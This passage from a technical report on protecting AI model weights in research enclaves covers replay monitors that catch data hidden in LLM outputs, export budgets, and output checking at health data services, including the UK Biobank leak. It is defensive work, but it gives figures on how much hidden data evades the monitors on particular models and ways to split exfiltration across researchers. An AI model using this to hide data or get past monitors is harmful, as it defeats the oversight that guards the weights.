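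Their monitor uses seven minimum gap sizes. For each size, they measured how often honest answers contain a mismatch despite a gap at least that wide. The monitor keeps a running score for each size that starts at 1. If such mismatches have been more frequent than expected, each new one raises the score and each answer without one lowers it. The monitor sounds the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

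The steps are sized so that honest traffic does not raise the scores on average. The chance that honest traffic ever reaches a score of 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that the calibration data is unrepresentative, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration. Researchers who keep changing their prompts could easily break that condition.

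Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, in simulated runs of 250 answers. It caught a weaker attacker, who did not know the seed, in every run and raised no false alarms on honest runs. The median number of answers before detection was between 6 and 14, depending on the model. They also tried the per-token rule from Rinberg and colleagues, with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised an alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest runs and never caught the weaker attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm policy to the developer, so the comparison tests only one way of using their rule.

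A stronger attacker, who knew the seed, was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every run with 0.026 bits of hidden data per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected no runs within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. This model produces more honest mismatches despite wide gaps, so an attack stands out less. Because 0.03 was the highest rate tested on this model, nobody knows how much more an attacker could hide, or whether the attack would stay hidden over thousands of answers. A developer can make this attack harder by keeping the seed on a different machine from the one that runs the model.

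The table compares these rates for a payload of 10¹² bits, or 125 GB. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different models and texts.

| Check on outgoing text | Possible hidden data per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.2 bits | 58 billion |
| Filter for improbable text | 1.4 to 2.7 bits | 370 to 710 billion |
| Replay, upper limit on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.09 bits | 12 trillion |
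| Replay with pooled evidence, undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 bits | 33 trillion |

As uncompressed text, 33 trillion tokens would take more than 2,000 years to send over the 16-kilobit line. But a thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the 256-bit encryption key, which could be hidden in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

### Making the computation exactly repeatable

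Cankaya and colleagues argue that developers could remove most of the remaining slack by making the two runs identical. Many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and group of requests are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes each result independent of the other requests in the group, reportedly with little loss of speed.

For an exact replay, the developer has to log the seeds, the software versions, which requests the server handled together and how it divided the work among processors. Exact replay should be easier in a research enclave than in a public service, because the developer controls both machines and most research can tolerate slower computation. Any mismatch would then justify an investigation.

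### Replaying research code

The same method can cover the results of experiments. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes requiring a data centre's operator to show that a permitted computation on recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry.

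In an enclave, the researcher would declare the code, the dataset, the model version and the seeds. A trusted machine would then run the same code on the same inputs. For the earlier experiment on true and false statements, it would record the activations again, retrain the classifier and compare the accuracy figures. Rounding helps here too, because results of 91.32 and 91.33 per cent both round to 91.3. Two acceptable values remain only if the results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 91.349 and 91.351, and the choice between them could hide at most one bit.

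Larger exports leave more room to hide data. One layer's activations for the 10,000 statements are 82 million numbers. If harmless differences made the last bit of each number unpredictable, about 10 MB of the 164 MB file could be stolen data. The gateway could drop those bits, or it could release the trusted machine's copy instead of the original, so that an intruder would have to take over the trusted machine to hide anything. The studies above measured only text from language models, so the room for hidden data in research code's output is unknown. It may be large for experiments that involve training, since small rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps.

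A successful replay shows that the declared code produced the result, but that code may be malicious. Code that openly copied the weights into its output would pass, because the second run would copy them too. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude cases where a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. Someone therefore has to read the code before it runs, and its output still needs limits on format and size. The enclave should also assign the seeds, since an intruder who chose them could influence the results without causing a mismatch.

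### Notes, figures and interactive work

Replay can't check a note that a person wrote, because no declared program produces it. The developer has to assume that a thief could use all of the note's compressed size to carry hidden data. A 300-word note has about 400 tokens and would compress to about 110 bytes at 2.2 bits per token.

Figures are easier to handle because the researcher can export only the plotted numbers and draw the chart outside the environment. A chart saved as a 100 KB image can hold far more data than it shows. If it plots 200 values that need 10 bits each, the numbers take up only 250 bytes, and the trusted machine can check them by replay.

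In interactive work, a researcher looks at one result before deciding what to run next. The enclave can record the commands and replay them all at the end, but by then a remote researcher has already received the intermediate results, and an intruder could have hidden data in them. This is another reason to have researchers work at terminals inside the protected area.

The outputs of AI agents that use outside tools are also hard to reproduce, because a web search may return something different on the second run. So the enclave has to record each tool's response and give the recording to the trusted machine.

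## Adding up exports across sessions, projects and researchers

A researcher with an allowance of 1 GB a month would need more than ten years to export a 125 GB payload. Forty researchers with the same allowance could together export it in just over three months. A per-person limit therefore protects the weights only if the developer also limits the total. A per-session limit protects them even less, because a researcher can start another session.

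Even if the researchers aren't conspiring, an intruder who controls the enclave's computers could hide a different piece of the weights in each person's files, then collect the pieces from the researchers' less secure computers outside. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chip designs have a similar problem, because they cannot stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations to take data out.

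Monitoring each researcher separately has the same weakness. The monitor built by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues needed a median of 85 answers to catch one kind of attack on Qwen3-32B. If a developer ran a separate copy for each of 40 researchers, an attacker who spread the stolen data evenly across them could probably send about 2,000 answers before any copy raised the alarm. False alarms would also become more common. If each copy had a 1 per cent risk of ever raising one, the risk that at least one of the 40 would do so would be about 33 per cent. A single monitor for everyone avoids both problems if the researchers' prompts are similar enough to share one calibration.

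### Forty researchers over 18 months

Suppose a research programme gives 40 people access to a trillion-parameter model for 18 months, and each exports 1 GB a month:

40 × 1 GB × 18 = 720 GB

The figures in this example are illustrative, but 1 GB a month is realistic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that the API calls and AI agents of about 20 people who work on AI safety together produce 5 GB of outgoing data a week, or slightly more than 1 GB per person per month.

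The total of 720 GB is almost six times the 125 GB payload. If a thief can secretly use 10 per cent of the exported bits, at most 72 GB of the weights can leak, or 3.6 GB if the thief can use only 0.5 per cent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Total exported | Leak at 10% | Leak at 0.5% | Payload |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 720 GB | 72 GB | 3.6 GB | 125 GB |
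| 100 researchers | 1,800 GB | 180 GB | 9 GB | 125 GB |
| 3 GB a month each | 2,160 GB | 216 GB | 10.8 GB | 125 GB |
| 36 months | 1,440 GB | 144 GB | 7.2 GB | 125 GB |
| Thief removes half the weights | 720 GB | 72 GB | 3.6 GB | 62 GB |
| Thief needs only 0.1 bits per weight | 720 GB | 72 GB | 3.6 GB | 12.5 GB |
| 100 MB a month each | 72 GB | 7.2 GB | 0.36 GB | 125 GB |

If the usable fraction is 0.5 per cent, the leak stays below the payload in every row. If it is 10 per cent, the leak does so only in the first and last rows. The programme's safety therefore depends mostly on the usable fraction, for which there is limited evidence. The 10 per cent figure comes from experiments on hiding data in English words, and the 0.5 per cent figure comes from replaying one 30-billion-parameter model's chatbot answers. Neither was measured on activations, charts or researchers' notes.

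Both fractions also refer to uncompressed text. In the replay tests, a thief could hide at most about 0.09 bits in each token. If the text is compressed to 1.4 bits per token before it leaves, those 0.09 bits are 6 per cent of the exported data. The 720 GB could then carry up to 46 GB of hidden data instead of 3.6 GB.

A developer who doesn't want to rely on content checks has to keep the total below the payload:

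125 GB ÷ (40 × 18) = 174 MB per researcher per month

With a tenfold safety margin, each researcher's monthly allowance falls to 17 MB, which is enough for more than 500 reports of 30 KB. But one layer's activations for the 10,000 true and false statements take up 164 MB, so exporting them would use more than nine months of that allowance.

The 16-kilobit-per-second line would itself cap the total exported over it, since it can carry only about 94 GB in 18 months. The developer still needs a ledger to divide that capacity fairly and to include exports from other sites or on disks in the total.

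### Why the ledger should charge by length

*Quantitative information flow* is a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output helps an observer to guess a secret. A common measure, min-entropy leakage, compares the observer's best chance of guessing correctly in one try before and after seeing the output:

leakage in bits = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

If the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, the output has leaked nine bits. A program with N possible outputs can leak at most log₂ N bits. For a B-bit message, this limit is B bits, as in the earlier counting argument.

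These upper limits add up across exports. A form with 60 possible contents can leak at most 5.9 bits. Three such forms have 216,000 possible combinations, so together they can leak at most 17.7 bits. The combined limit is the same even if the researcher reads one form before deciding what to put in the next.

The amounts that leak may not add up in this way. Suppose an intruder exports 1 MB of random numbers, and a month later exports 1 MB of the weights scrambled with those same numbers. Each file on its own reveals nothing about the weights, but anyone who has both can unscramble them. A ledger that counted only what each file revealed by itself would record no leak, while one that counted file length would record 2 MB, which more than covers the 1 MB of weights leaked.

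Even without shared random numbers, adding up estimates of separate leaks can understate the total. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) adds a correction to the sum for cases where some secrets are more likely than others. Weight files are an extreme case, because almost all possible files of that size would be useless as models.

A checked export can still count for less than its full size if a trusted machine has limited how many different files could pass. If replay and rounding leave 2^1,000 acceptable versions of a table, the ledger can count it as 1,000 bits, provided someone has also checked that the declared code doesn't copy out the weights. A reviewer's opinion that a file looks harmless isn't enough to justify a lower count.

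### Lessons from differential privacy

Other fields already set budgets for leaks that accumulate. *Differential privacy*, for example, is a way of publishing statistics about people by adding random noise to each answer. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε is called the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

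Privacy losses add up, so two answers with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined loss of at most 0.3 (Zhang and He, 2023, *DProvDB*). The simplest way to enforce a privacy budget is to add up the losses so far and refuse any query that would take the total over the limit, as *Cookie Monster* (2024) does for measuring advertising. An enclave can apply the same rule to the number of bits it exports.

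Researchers usually choose their next query after seeing the last answer, which complicates some kinds of privacy accounting. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) gives a general condition for a valid budget. At each step, the old budget must be at least the amount the query uses plus the budget that remains. Subtracting the bits each query exports from the budget meets this condition exactly.

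In Zhang and He's analysis, when analysts pool their answers, the combined loss is at least the largest individual loss and at most the sum of the losses. For the 40 researchers, who each export 18 GB over the programme, the equivalent range is 18 GB to 720 GB. The lower figure applies if everyone exports the same files. The developer can bring the total closer to 18 GB by exporting each file once and letting colleagues share the copy outside, since sharing it uses no more of the budget.

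Some real systems give each user a separate budget, on the assumption that users won't cooperate. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a service that does this for analysts who study how LinkedIn's members respond to content. This assumption may be reasonable for competing businesses, but it fails if one intruder controls all the accounts.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets can fail even if nobody cooperates. It studies W3C's *Attribution Level 1*, a draft web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their adverts lead to purchases. One advertiser's results can influence its bids, and therefore which adverts a person sees next. Those adverts become part of the data behind another advertiser's results, so the second advertiser can learn more than its own budget allows. A limit on the total number of exported bits doesn't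 have this problem, because it holds however much one project's results influence another's.

A safe value of ε, the limit on privacy loss in differential privacy, can't be converted into a safe number of gigabytes for weight exports, because privacy loss doesn't depend on the size of the output. Answering without noise whether a named person is in a database takes only one bit, but it destroys that person's privacy. A 1 GB file that doesn't depend on the person's record causes no privacy loss. For model weights, one bit is negligible, while a 1 GB file could contain almost 1 per cent of the payload.

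Unlike an enclave's budget, a differential privacy budget can also recover. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) points out that a measure of the privacy loss so far can fall after a new answer. This makes sense for noisy answers, since a later one may make an observer less certain. But a thief who has received part of the weights keeps it, so later events should not reduce the recorded total.

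### How an export passes through the ledger

Suppose a researcher asks to export a 4 MB table. The ledger has separate balances for the researcher, the project and the *model family* (all versions that share most of their weights). The gateway releases the table only if each balance is at least 4 MB, then subtracts 4 MB from all three. Zhang and He use a similar ledger, with a row for each analyst, a column for each view of the data, and separate limits on rows, columns and the whole ledger.

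The family balance protects the weights. The other two divide the budget among users and help staff notice when someone exports far more than usual. All three count the bits sent over the line, including headers. The ledger should also include a fixed deduction for covert channels that nobody can measure. If engineers think these could carry up to 100 bits per second, the deduction is about 33 MB a month.

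A failed transfer should still count against the allowance, since some of the data may have arrived. *BR-MoE* (Rezaei, 2026) uses this rule in an untested design for publishing summaries of traffic-camera video. The design also keeps one permanent ledger for all recipients, because restarting a server doesn't erase what they have already learned.

Simultaneous requests at different sites can push exports over the limit. If 5 MB remains and two gateways each approve a 4 MB file before comparing balances, 8 MB leaves. LinkedIn's service allows a brief mismatch of this kind between its data centres. An enclave can avoid it by giving each site a fixed share in advance, provided the shares add up to no more than the family's total.

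A refusal uses very little of the budget, but it does use some if the researcher is outside the enclave. A reply that says "approved" or gives one of 15 standard reasons for refusal carries 4 bits, while a reviewer's free-text explanation of 2,000 characters can carry 16,000 bits. The ledger should count the reply but not the refused file, which stayed inside. It should also limit the number of requests per session, because malicious software could otherwise signal through repeated refusals. W3C's draft standard hides refusals by returning an encrypted report full of zeros, but researchers need to know why their exports failed.

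### Resets and new model versions

Researcher and project balances can reset each month, because those resets only share out what is left in the family balance. The family balance should not reset while the weights are still worth stealing.

Systems for differential privacy can often refresh their budgets because they keep receiving new data. The advertising standard gives each period of browsing, such as a week, its own budget. *DPBalance* (2024) describes a system in which data "retires" after a certain amount has been revealed about it, while new data continues to arrive. Model weights stay the same from month to month, so each new monthly budget would allow more information to leak about the same weights.

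Each new version of a model should draw on what remains of the export budget it shares with earlier versions. If a base model and its fine-tuned version had separate budgets of 100 GB each, a thief could take half of a 125 GB payload from each without exceeding either limit. The halves would come from slightly different versions, but most of the weights would probably still fit together. A model trained from scratch can have its own full budget.

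Some fine-tuned models need a much smaller export budget of their own, because a thief may need only the fine-tuned changes if the original model is public or has already leaked. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical LoRA adapter, which stores such changes, at 10 to 200 MB. The 20 researchers in its estimate, together exporting 5 GB a week, would take between 20 minutes and seven hours to export that much data.

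The payload estimate may also fall during the programme. Suppose the 40 researchers have exported 80 GB when someone shows that the payload is 62 GB instead of 125 GB. The developer can stop all further exports, but cannot recall the 80 GB. This is a strong reason to set the original budget well below the estimated payload.

A project leader can safely move allowance between members of the project, since the total stays the same. Increasing the family's budget, however, weakens the protection for everyone. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. A budget increase should meet the same standard, ideally with neither person working on the project that requested it. The independent counter on the outgoing line should also enforce the total, since an intruder might take over the ledger.

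### Changing the weights so that pieces don't fit

The family balance could reset safely if weights stolen in one month didn't fit together with those stolen in the next. A *moving-target defence* aims to achieve this by regularly transforming the weights, as described earlier. In a simple version, the developer reorders the neurons in one layer and adjusts the next layer to match, so the model's answers stay the same. Greenblatt suggested this in his post for Redwood Research and noted that the reordering is very fast.

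If this worked perfectly, a developer who changed the weights every month would force a thief to take the whole payload within one month. The 40 researchers together export 40 GB a month, about a third of the payload, so the programme would be safe without content checks, however long it lasted.

But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can partly undo such changes. An attacker could also avoid the problem by saving one complete copy inside the enclave and sending out pieces of it, so the developer would also have to search for large unexplained files. The defence may slow an attacker, but it is too uncertain to justify resetting the family balance.

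### Sharing the budget fairly

If all projects share a single export limit, one project can use up the allowance that others were counting on. Zhang and He describe an outside analyst who asks first and leaves nothing for the company's own staff. They propose giving each analyst a budget proportional to a privilege level from 1 to 10. In an enclave, this ranking could be unfair to outside evaluators, particularly if the company whose model they were evaluating set the levels. A committee that includes outsiders could set the shares instead.

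Tholoniat and colleagues addressed a harder version of the problem, in which anyone can create thousands of websites and use them to drain a shared budget. Their system sets quotas for sites and limits how many quotas a single user action can activate, so an attacker gains little from creating more sites. W3C has adopted the method in its draft. An enclave's operators know who its users are, but they should still set allowances for people and approved projects rather than for accounts or sessions, which are easy to multiply.

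Equal shares can also waste the budget. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) describes privacy budgets as all-or-nothing, because a task that receives less than it needs may produce nothing useful. Suppose 10 GB remains and ten projects each need to export a 2 GB dataset. Equal shares of 1 GB would be too small for any of them, but giving five projects the full 2 GB would let those five finish. Before choosing which five, the developer should ask whether all ten could do more of their analysis inside the environment.

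If unused allowances expire each month, researchers have a reason to export files they may never need. Those files use up the family balance and give a thief more places to hide data. But if allowances can be saved indefinitely, someone who saves 1 GB a month could export 18 GB at once after 18 months, and staff would find it hard to tell this from a theft. A developer could let people save up to three months' allowance and return the rest to a common pool, then let them request more from the pool later.

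The developer can also promise researchers more than the total, as airlines do with seats, because some will not use their full share. W3C suggests allowing for this when browser makers set the limit that all sites share. Under a fixed total of 125 GB, the developer could allow each of the 40 researchers 1 GB a month if they used less than 17 per cent of it on average. If everyone used the full amount, the budget would run out after about three months and all exports would have to stop.

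A reserve would let urgent work continue after that. The transcripts that METR read for its investigation of the OpenAI incident totalled roughly 600 MB, so a reserve of 1 per cent of the 125 GB would be enough to export a similar collection twice.

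## Manual output checking in secure research data services

Like weight enclaves, services that let researchers study confidential records, such as tax returns or patients' files, have to keep sensitive data inside while letting findings out. Most of these services rely on *output checking*, in which a trained person looks at each file a researcher wants to take out and decides whether to release it.

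Checkers mostly guard against accidental disclosure. *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks* (Ritchie and Springbett) gives the example of a table of earnings in a small village, which could reveal the highest earner's income without the researcher noticing.

### The Five Safes

Many British services plan their protections with a framework called the Five Safes, which grew out of a four-part version that the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) published in 2003. Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains each part as a question:

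- Safe people: do the researchers have suitable training, and do they understand their part in protecting the data?
- Safe projects: is the research lawful, and does it make good use of the data?
- Safe data: how easily could someone identify a person in the records?
- Safe settings: what technical controls limit access?
- Safe outputs: could the released results still reveal something about a person?

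A service assesses each part separately but judges its overall security on all five together. For example, if the records are so detailed that someone could easily recognise a patient, the service can compensate with stricter controls on access and outputs.

### Small counts and subtraction

The most familiar rule of output checking is a minimum count. OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on NHS patient records, run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute. Its *Review process for release requests* tells researchers to remove every count of 7 or fewer, then round the rest. HIC, a Scottish service, sets the minimum at 5 in its *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*.

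A minimum count doesn't protect people if a researcher releases two similar tables. Suppose the first table shows that a clinic has 49 patients, 12 of them with depression. One patient moves away, the researcher runs the analysis again, and the second table shows 48 patients and 11 with depression. Every count is above the minimum, but anyone who subtracts one table from the other learns that the patient who left had depression.

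If the researcher rounds to the nearest 5, both tables show 50 patients and 10 with depression, so the difference disappears. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* suggests this kind of rounding, and warns that small changes between two runs may prevent the release of the second table. Rounding doesn't always hide that something changed. Counts of 13 and 12 round to 15 and 10, but a reader can only tell that the true difference is between 1 and 9.

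The researcher has to round counts before calculating anything from them. If a table gives rounded counts of 10 and 50 and a rate of 24.5 per cent, calculated from the original 12 and 49, a reader can multiply 50 by 24.5 per cent and recover the 12.

### From request to release at OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY's researchers never handle the raw patient records. They send in code and can view the resulting tables and charts inside the secure environment with a tool called Airlock. They must check the results for disclosure risks before they request a release. They then fill in a form that explains what each file shows, how many people it covers, what they have removed or rounded, and how the file relates to earlier ones.

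According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), two checkers then see the same files as the researcher and independently grade each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file is approved subject to change if it has a fixable fault, such as an unrounded count, which the researcher has to correct before submitting the file again. Checkers reject kinds of output that the platform doesn't release, such as some results for individual medical practices. The files leave once both checkers have approved them. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* explains that only people with the right role on the project can view the released files until publication.

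OpenSAFELY limits each file to 16 MB and each table to 5,000 rows, and accepts only a few file types. It prefers to release the numbers behind a chart instead of the chart itself, because a table is easier to check and the researcher can redraw the chart outside without another request. Until a result has passed output checking, researchers may not read it out to a colleague, copy it by hand or show it on a shared screen.

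OpenSAFELY's output checkers are experienced data scientists from the Bennett Institute and two other universities. They take a course developed at the University of the West of England, which covers both the statistics and how to deal with a researcher who is unhappy about a refusal. The final assessment includes practice requests and an essay-style question (Bennett Institute, *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service*, 2023). The platform keeps an audit record of the whole exchange between checkers and researchers, including requested changes and replies (Bennett Institute, 2025).

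The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service handled 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and that the monthly number rose from under 10 to over 40. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers answered 49 per cent of requests within two days and 91 per cent within seven. They also timed their reviews of 75 requests. About 55 per cent of these reviews took less than 10 minutes, and about 95 per cent took less than 30.

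The reasons for rejection suggest that checkers spend most of their effort on careless mistakes. Unrounded counts account for about 30 per cent of OpenSAFELY's rejections, poor explanations for 25 per cent and improperly removed small counts for 20 per cent. Missing underlying data and unsupported file types account for about 10 per cent each.

### The ONS Secure Research Service

The ONS runs one of Britain's largest services of this kind. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* reports that the service could reach more than 5,000 accredited researchers, who can use over 140 datasets for more than 800 projects. Two checkers independently review every output by hand.

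The outputs can be tables, descriptive text or whole papers. ONS staff check that each one fits the aims of the approved project and protects the people in the data, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. Data owners can add their own rules. DfE (2024), a policy from England's Department for Education, has separate rules for records on children in need and children in care, and for some types of output, such as regressions.

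In 2023 the Bennett Institute gave ONS's turnaround time for output checks as five days. ONS later warned in its *Service updates* of longer waits for outputs because of high demand from researchers. A weight enclave could have the same delays. If a study needs ten rounds of results and each release takes five working days, the releases alone take ten weeks. Researchers can avoid most of this delay if they can view intermediate results inside the secure environment, as OpenSAFELY's researchers can, and request a release only at the end.

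### Fixed rules and judgement

A service could refuse every table that contains a count below the minimum. Checkers can apply this rule quickly, but it blocks harmless results and lets harmful ones through. It would block a table showing that a town has 3 hospitals, which reveals nothing private, but would allow both tables in the depression example.

OpenSAFELY treats its rules as guidelines, and its checkers consider the context of each output. The Bennett Institute's *'Safe Outputs' and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) calls this a principles-based approach. The paper acknowledges that reviews take longer and checkers need special training, but argues that researchers can get more use out of the data.

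*Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* argues that judgement also suits a service's staffing needs. The paper borrows a classification of customer demand from operations management, in which "runners" are orders that arrive all the time and "strangers" are rare ones. An output checker could clear common types of table in minutes and leave more time for unfamiliar ones.

An enclave that holds model weights needs both fixed rules and judgement. The limit on how many bits can leave has to be a fixed rule, because if researchers could argue for exceptions, a thief could too. Judgement is more useful for deciding whether an experiment needs the data a researcher asks to export.

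### Semi-automated checks and trained models

Software can apply the routine rules and leave the difficult decisions to people. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a British project that develops this approach. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* sorts outputs by class of statistic and lists the rules for each class, so checkers don't have to work out the risks of every average or regression from scratch. A program can test a table against the rules for its class, flag a count of 3, and leave a person to decide whether it matters. A related project called SOAR examined whether the ONS service could use semi-automated checks.

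Trained machine-learning models are harder to check because they can contain records that nobody can see by opening the file. In a neural network, any memorised records are spread across the weights. The oversight committee of UK Biobank, a collection of health data on half a million volunteers, warns that someone could prompt a model trained on individual records to reproduce them (UK Biobank (2026)). Some simpler models store records directly. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by comparing the patient with stored examples, so exporting the model also exports those examples.

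The earlier finding by Morris and colleagues that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough upper limit. If that held for a medical model with a million parameters, the model could store 450 KB, enough for 32-byte records on about 14,000 people. A service can estimate the actual risk by attacking the model before release, for example by testing whether it is more confident about the patients it trained on than about others.

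An enclave also has to review small trained models, such as the probes that interpretability researchers use. The checker looks for the large model's weights in the file, but a probe is only about 16 KB, so it could hold at most a tiny fraction of them.

### The UK Biobank exports

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer records on individual participants, without names or addresses. In two of the cases, the lead researcher at a Chinese hospital said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account to export the data. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it.

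Since August 2024 UK Biobank had marked its original data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data and then exported it as results. For the "safe outputs" part of the Five Safes, UK Biobank had relied on reviewing researchers' publications, which happens long after the data has left.

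In March, a month before the tip-off, medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, pointed out UK Biobank's apparent lack of output checking in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026). HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* says that most secure environments for health data already checked outputs before release. UK Biobank had been planning an automated checking system, partly because it estimated that manual checking would need more than 80 full-time staff.

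On 23 April UK Biobank closed its research platform to all users and stopped the analyses that were running. Researchers complained of threatened thesis deadlines and missed conference submissions. Collins's *UKB-RAP* (2026) set out a plan to reopen the platform in stages from September, at first without downloads, then with limited manual checking, and by early 2027 with automated checks. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, adds that UK Biobank would vet the identity and qualifications of researchers and their institutions more thoroughly.

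This case shows developers that output checks are much easier to set up before the first researcher arrives. It also shows the limits of marking certain files as protected. An intruder in a weight enclave could copy part of the weights into a new file and label it a results table, so the checks have to cover everything that leaves.

UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected any of the listings. UK Biobank has since had to work through large audit logs going back to mid-2024, which may be incomplete. Until 2024 most researchers were allowed to download the data, so older copies are a further problem. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted the data.

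Researchers also leak data by accident when they publish their analysis code and leave participants' records in the same folder. UK Biobank scans the web for such mistakes every day, and suspended a major American university's access because one of its researchers had been careless.

### Why volume matters less for personal records

After the incident, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* announced a strict limit on the size of exported files. Such a limit makes it harder to copy the whole database, but a small file can still hold some data on every participant. A 16 MB file, the largest that OpenSAFELY releases, has room for 32 bytes on each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants, which is enough for a person's age, sex and several diagnosis codes.

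The same 16 MB is less than 1/7,800 of the 125 GB payload for a trillion-parameter model. Even if each of OpenSAFELY's 447 requests over 16 months had contained five files of the maximum size, the total would have been about 36 GB, well below the payload. Data services don't depend on these limits for their security, and some have relaxed them. NHS Digital's *Output your results* announces that the service has dropped its limit of 1,000 rows or 30 columns and will monitor how the change affects its staff.

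The difference in size also changes how much harm a mistake does. Wrongly releasing a single table that identifies a patient is enough to cause harm, whereas a thief who gets a 1 MB file of stolen weights past a checker still needs another 124,999 like it. A weight enclave can therefore tolerate far more checking errors than a health service can, as long as the cap on total output holds.

### What a checker can see

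A person can read a table of 20 rows and notice that one column makes no sense, but the activations from one layer for 10,000 statements consist of 82 million numbers. Reading them at one per second would take 22,800 hours and would probably reveal nothing, because stolen data hidden in the last digits looks like ordinary variation. Replay on a trusted machine, described earlier, is much better suited to checking activations.

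Checkers are more useful at the start of an experiment, when they can read the code and compare it with the stated purpose, which replay can't do. For example, a competent checker should ask why a refusal test needs to open the weight file. OpenSAFELY's practice of asking what each file shows and how it differs from earlier versions would also work well in an enclave.

The "safe data" part of the Five Safes has no good equivalent for model weights. A health service can remove names and make locations less precise before researchers see the records, but altering a model's weights in a similar way would change the model the researchers came to study.

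A more serious difference is that data services mainly deal with honest people who make mistakes. Training, clear forms and polite refusals work well on someone who forgot to round a count, but do little against an intruder who has read the checking manual and produces files that follow every rule. OpenSAFELY's figures measure how quickly its checkers clear requests from cooperative researchers. They do not measure how often the checkers would catch such an intruder.

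The effect of penalties also depends on who is trying to take data out. Genomics England's *Airlock tool* warns that if a researcher takes a screenshot of the protected environment, the whole institution could lose its access. This gives colleagues a reason to watch each other, and the threat would probably deter evaluators who want to be invited back. It wouldn't deter a state that wants a copy of a frontier model and doesn't care about future access. And if malicious software hides the data in an honest researcher's file, the penalty falls on that researcher instead of the attacker.

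### How many checkers an enclave would need

OpenSAFELY's checking times give a rough estimate of how many staff are needed. Suppose two checkers each spend 15 minutes on every request, and a full-time checker has 1,200 hours a year for this work after holidays, training and correspondence. If the 40 researchers from the earlier example each make two requests a week for 50 weeks, their 4,000 requests take 2,000 hours to check, which requires about 1.7 full-time checkers. If half the requests come with new code that each checker reads for an extra hour, the work triples to 6,000 hours, which requires five.

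| Flow of requests | Requests per year | Hours of checking | Full-time checkers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenSAFELY's rate in late 2022 | 480 | 240 | 0.2 |
| 40 researchers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| 40 researchers, with code review | 4,000 | 6,000 | 5 |
| AI agents that make 1,000 requests a day | 365,000 | 182,500 | 152 |

The assumptions agree reasonably well with UK Biobank's estimate. At half an hour per request, 80 checkers could handle 192,000 requests a year, or about seven for each of the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform.

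Five checkers for 40 researchers is a noticeable expense, but a small one for a company that trains frontier models. Finding them may be harder than paying them, because they need to understand machine-learning code and security, and they shouldn't belong to the team whose exports they approve. Even with a lighter workload, the enclave would need at least three or four checkers so that two are always available, even when someone is ill or on holiday.

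Manual checking of everything becomes impractical when AI agents do most of the research. A developer could then have people check every large or unusual export and a random sample of the rest. Three full-time checkers would be enough to check one in 50 of the 1,000 daily requests. If a thief sent the payload in 125,000 files of 1 MB, checkers would examine about 2,500 of them at that rate. A health service could hardly accept such sampling, since any unchecked file might expose a patient. In an enclave, sampling helps only if the checkers can recognise a tampered file using replay.

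### AI-assisted checking

UK Biobank's planned system shows how software could take over most of the work. The tender, UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), describes a contract worth about £2 million. One part of the system rates each file red, amber or green by how much sensitive information it seems to contain. A second part scores the researcher's credibility, which influences how people review the amber files. UK Biobank argues that manual checks are costly, can't keep up with its growth and aren't failsafe.

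The credibility score would make it easier for thieves to get weights out of an enclave. In two of the three cases behind the Xianyu listings, the person who exported the data had reportedly borrowed a registered colleague's account, and would have had the colleague's score too. An intruder who controls a weight enclave's computers could look for the researcher with the best record and hide the weights in that person's files. A developer can use past behaviour to pick out requests for extra scrutiny, but shouldn't reduce scrutiny for people with good records.

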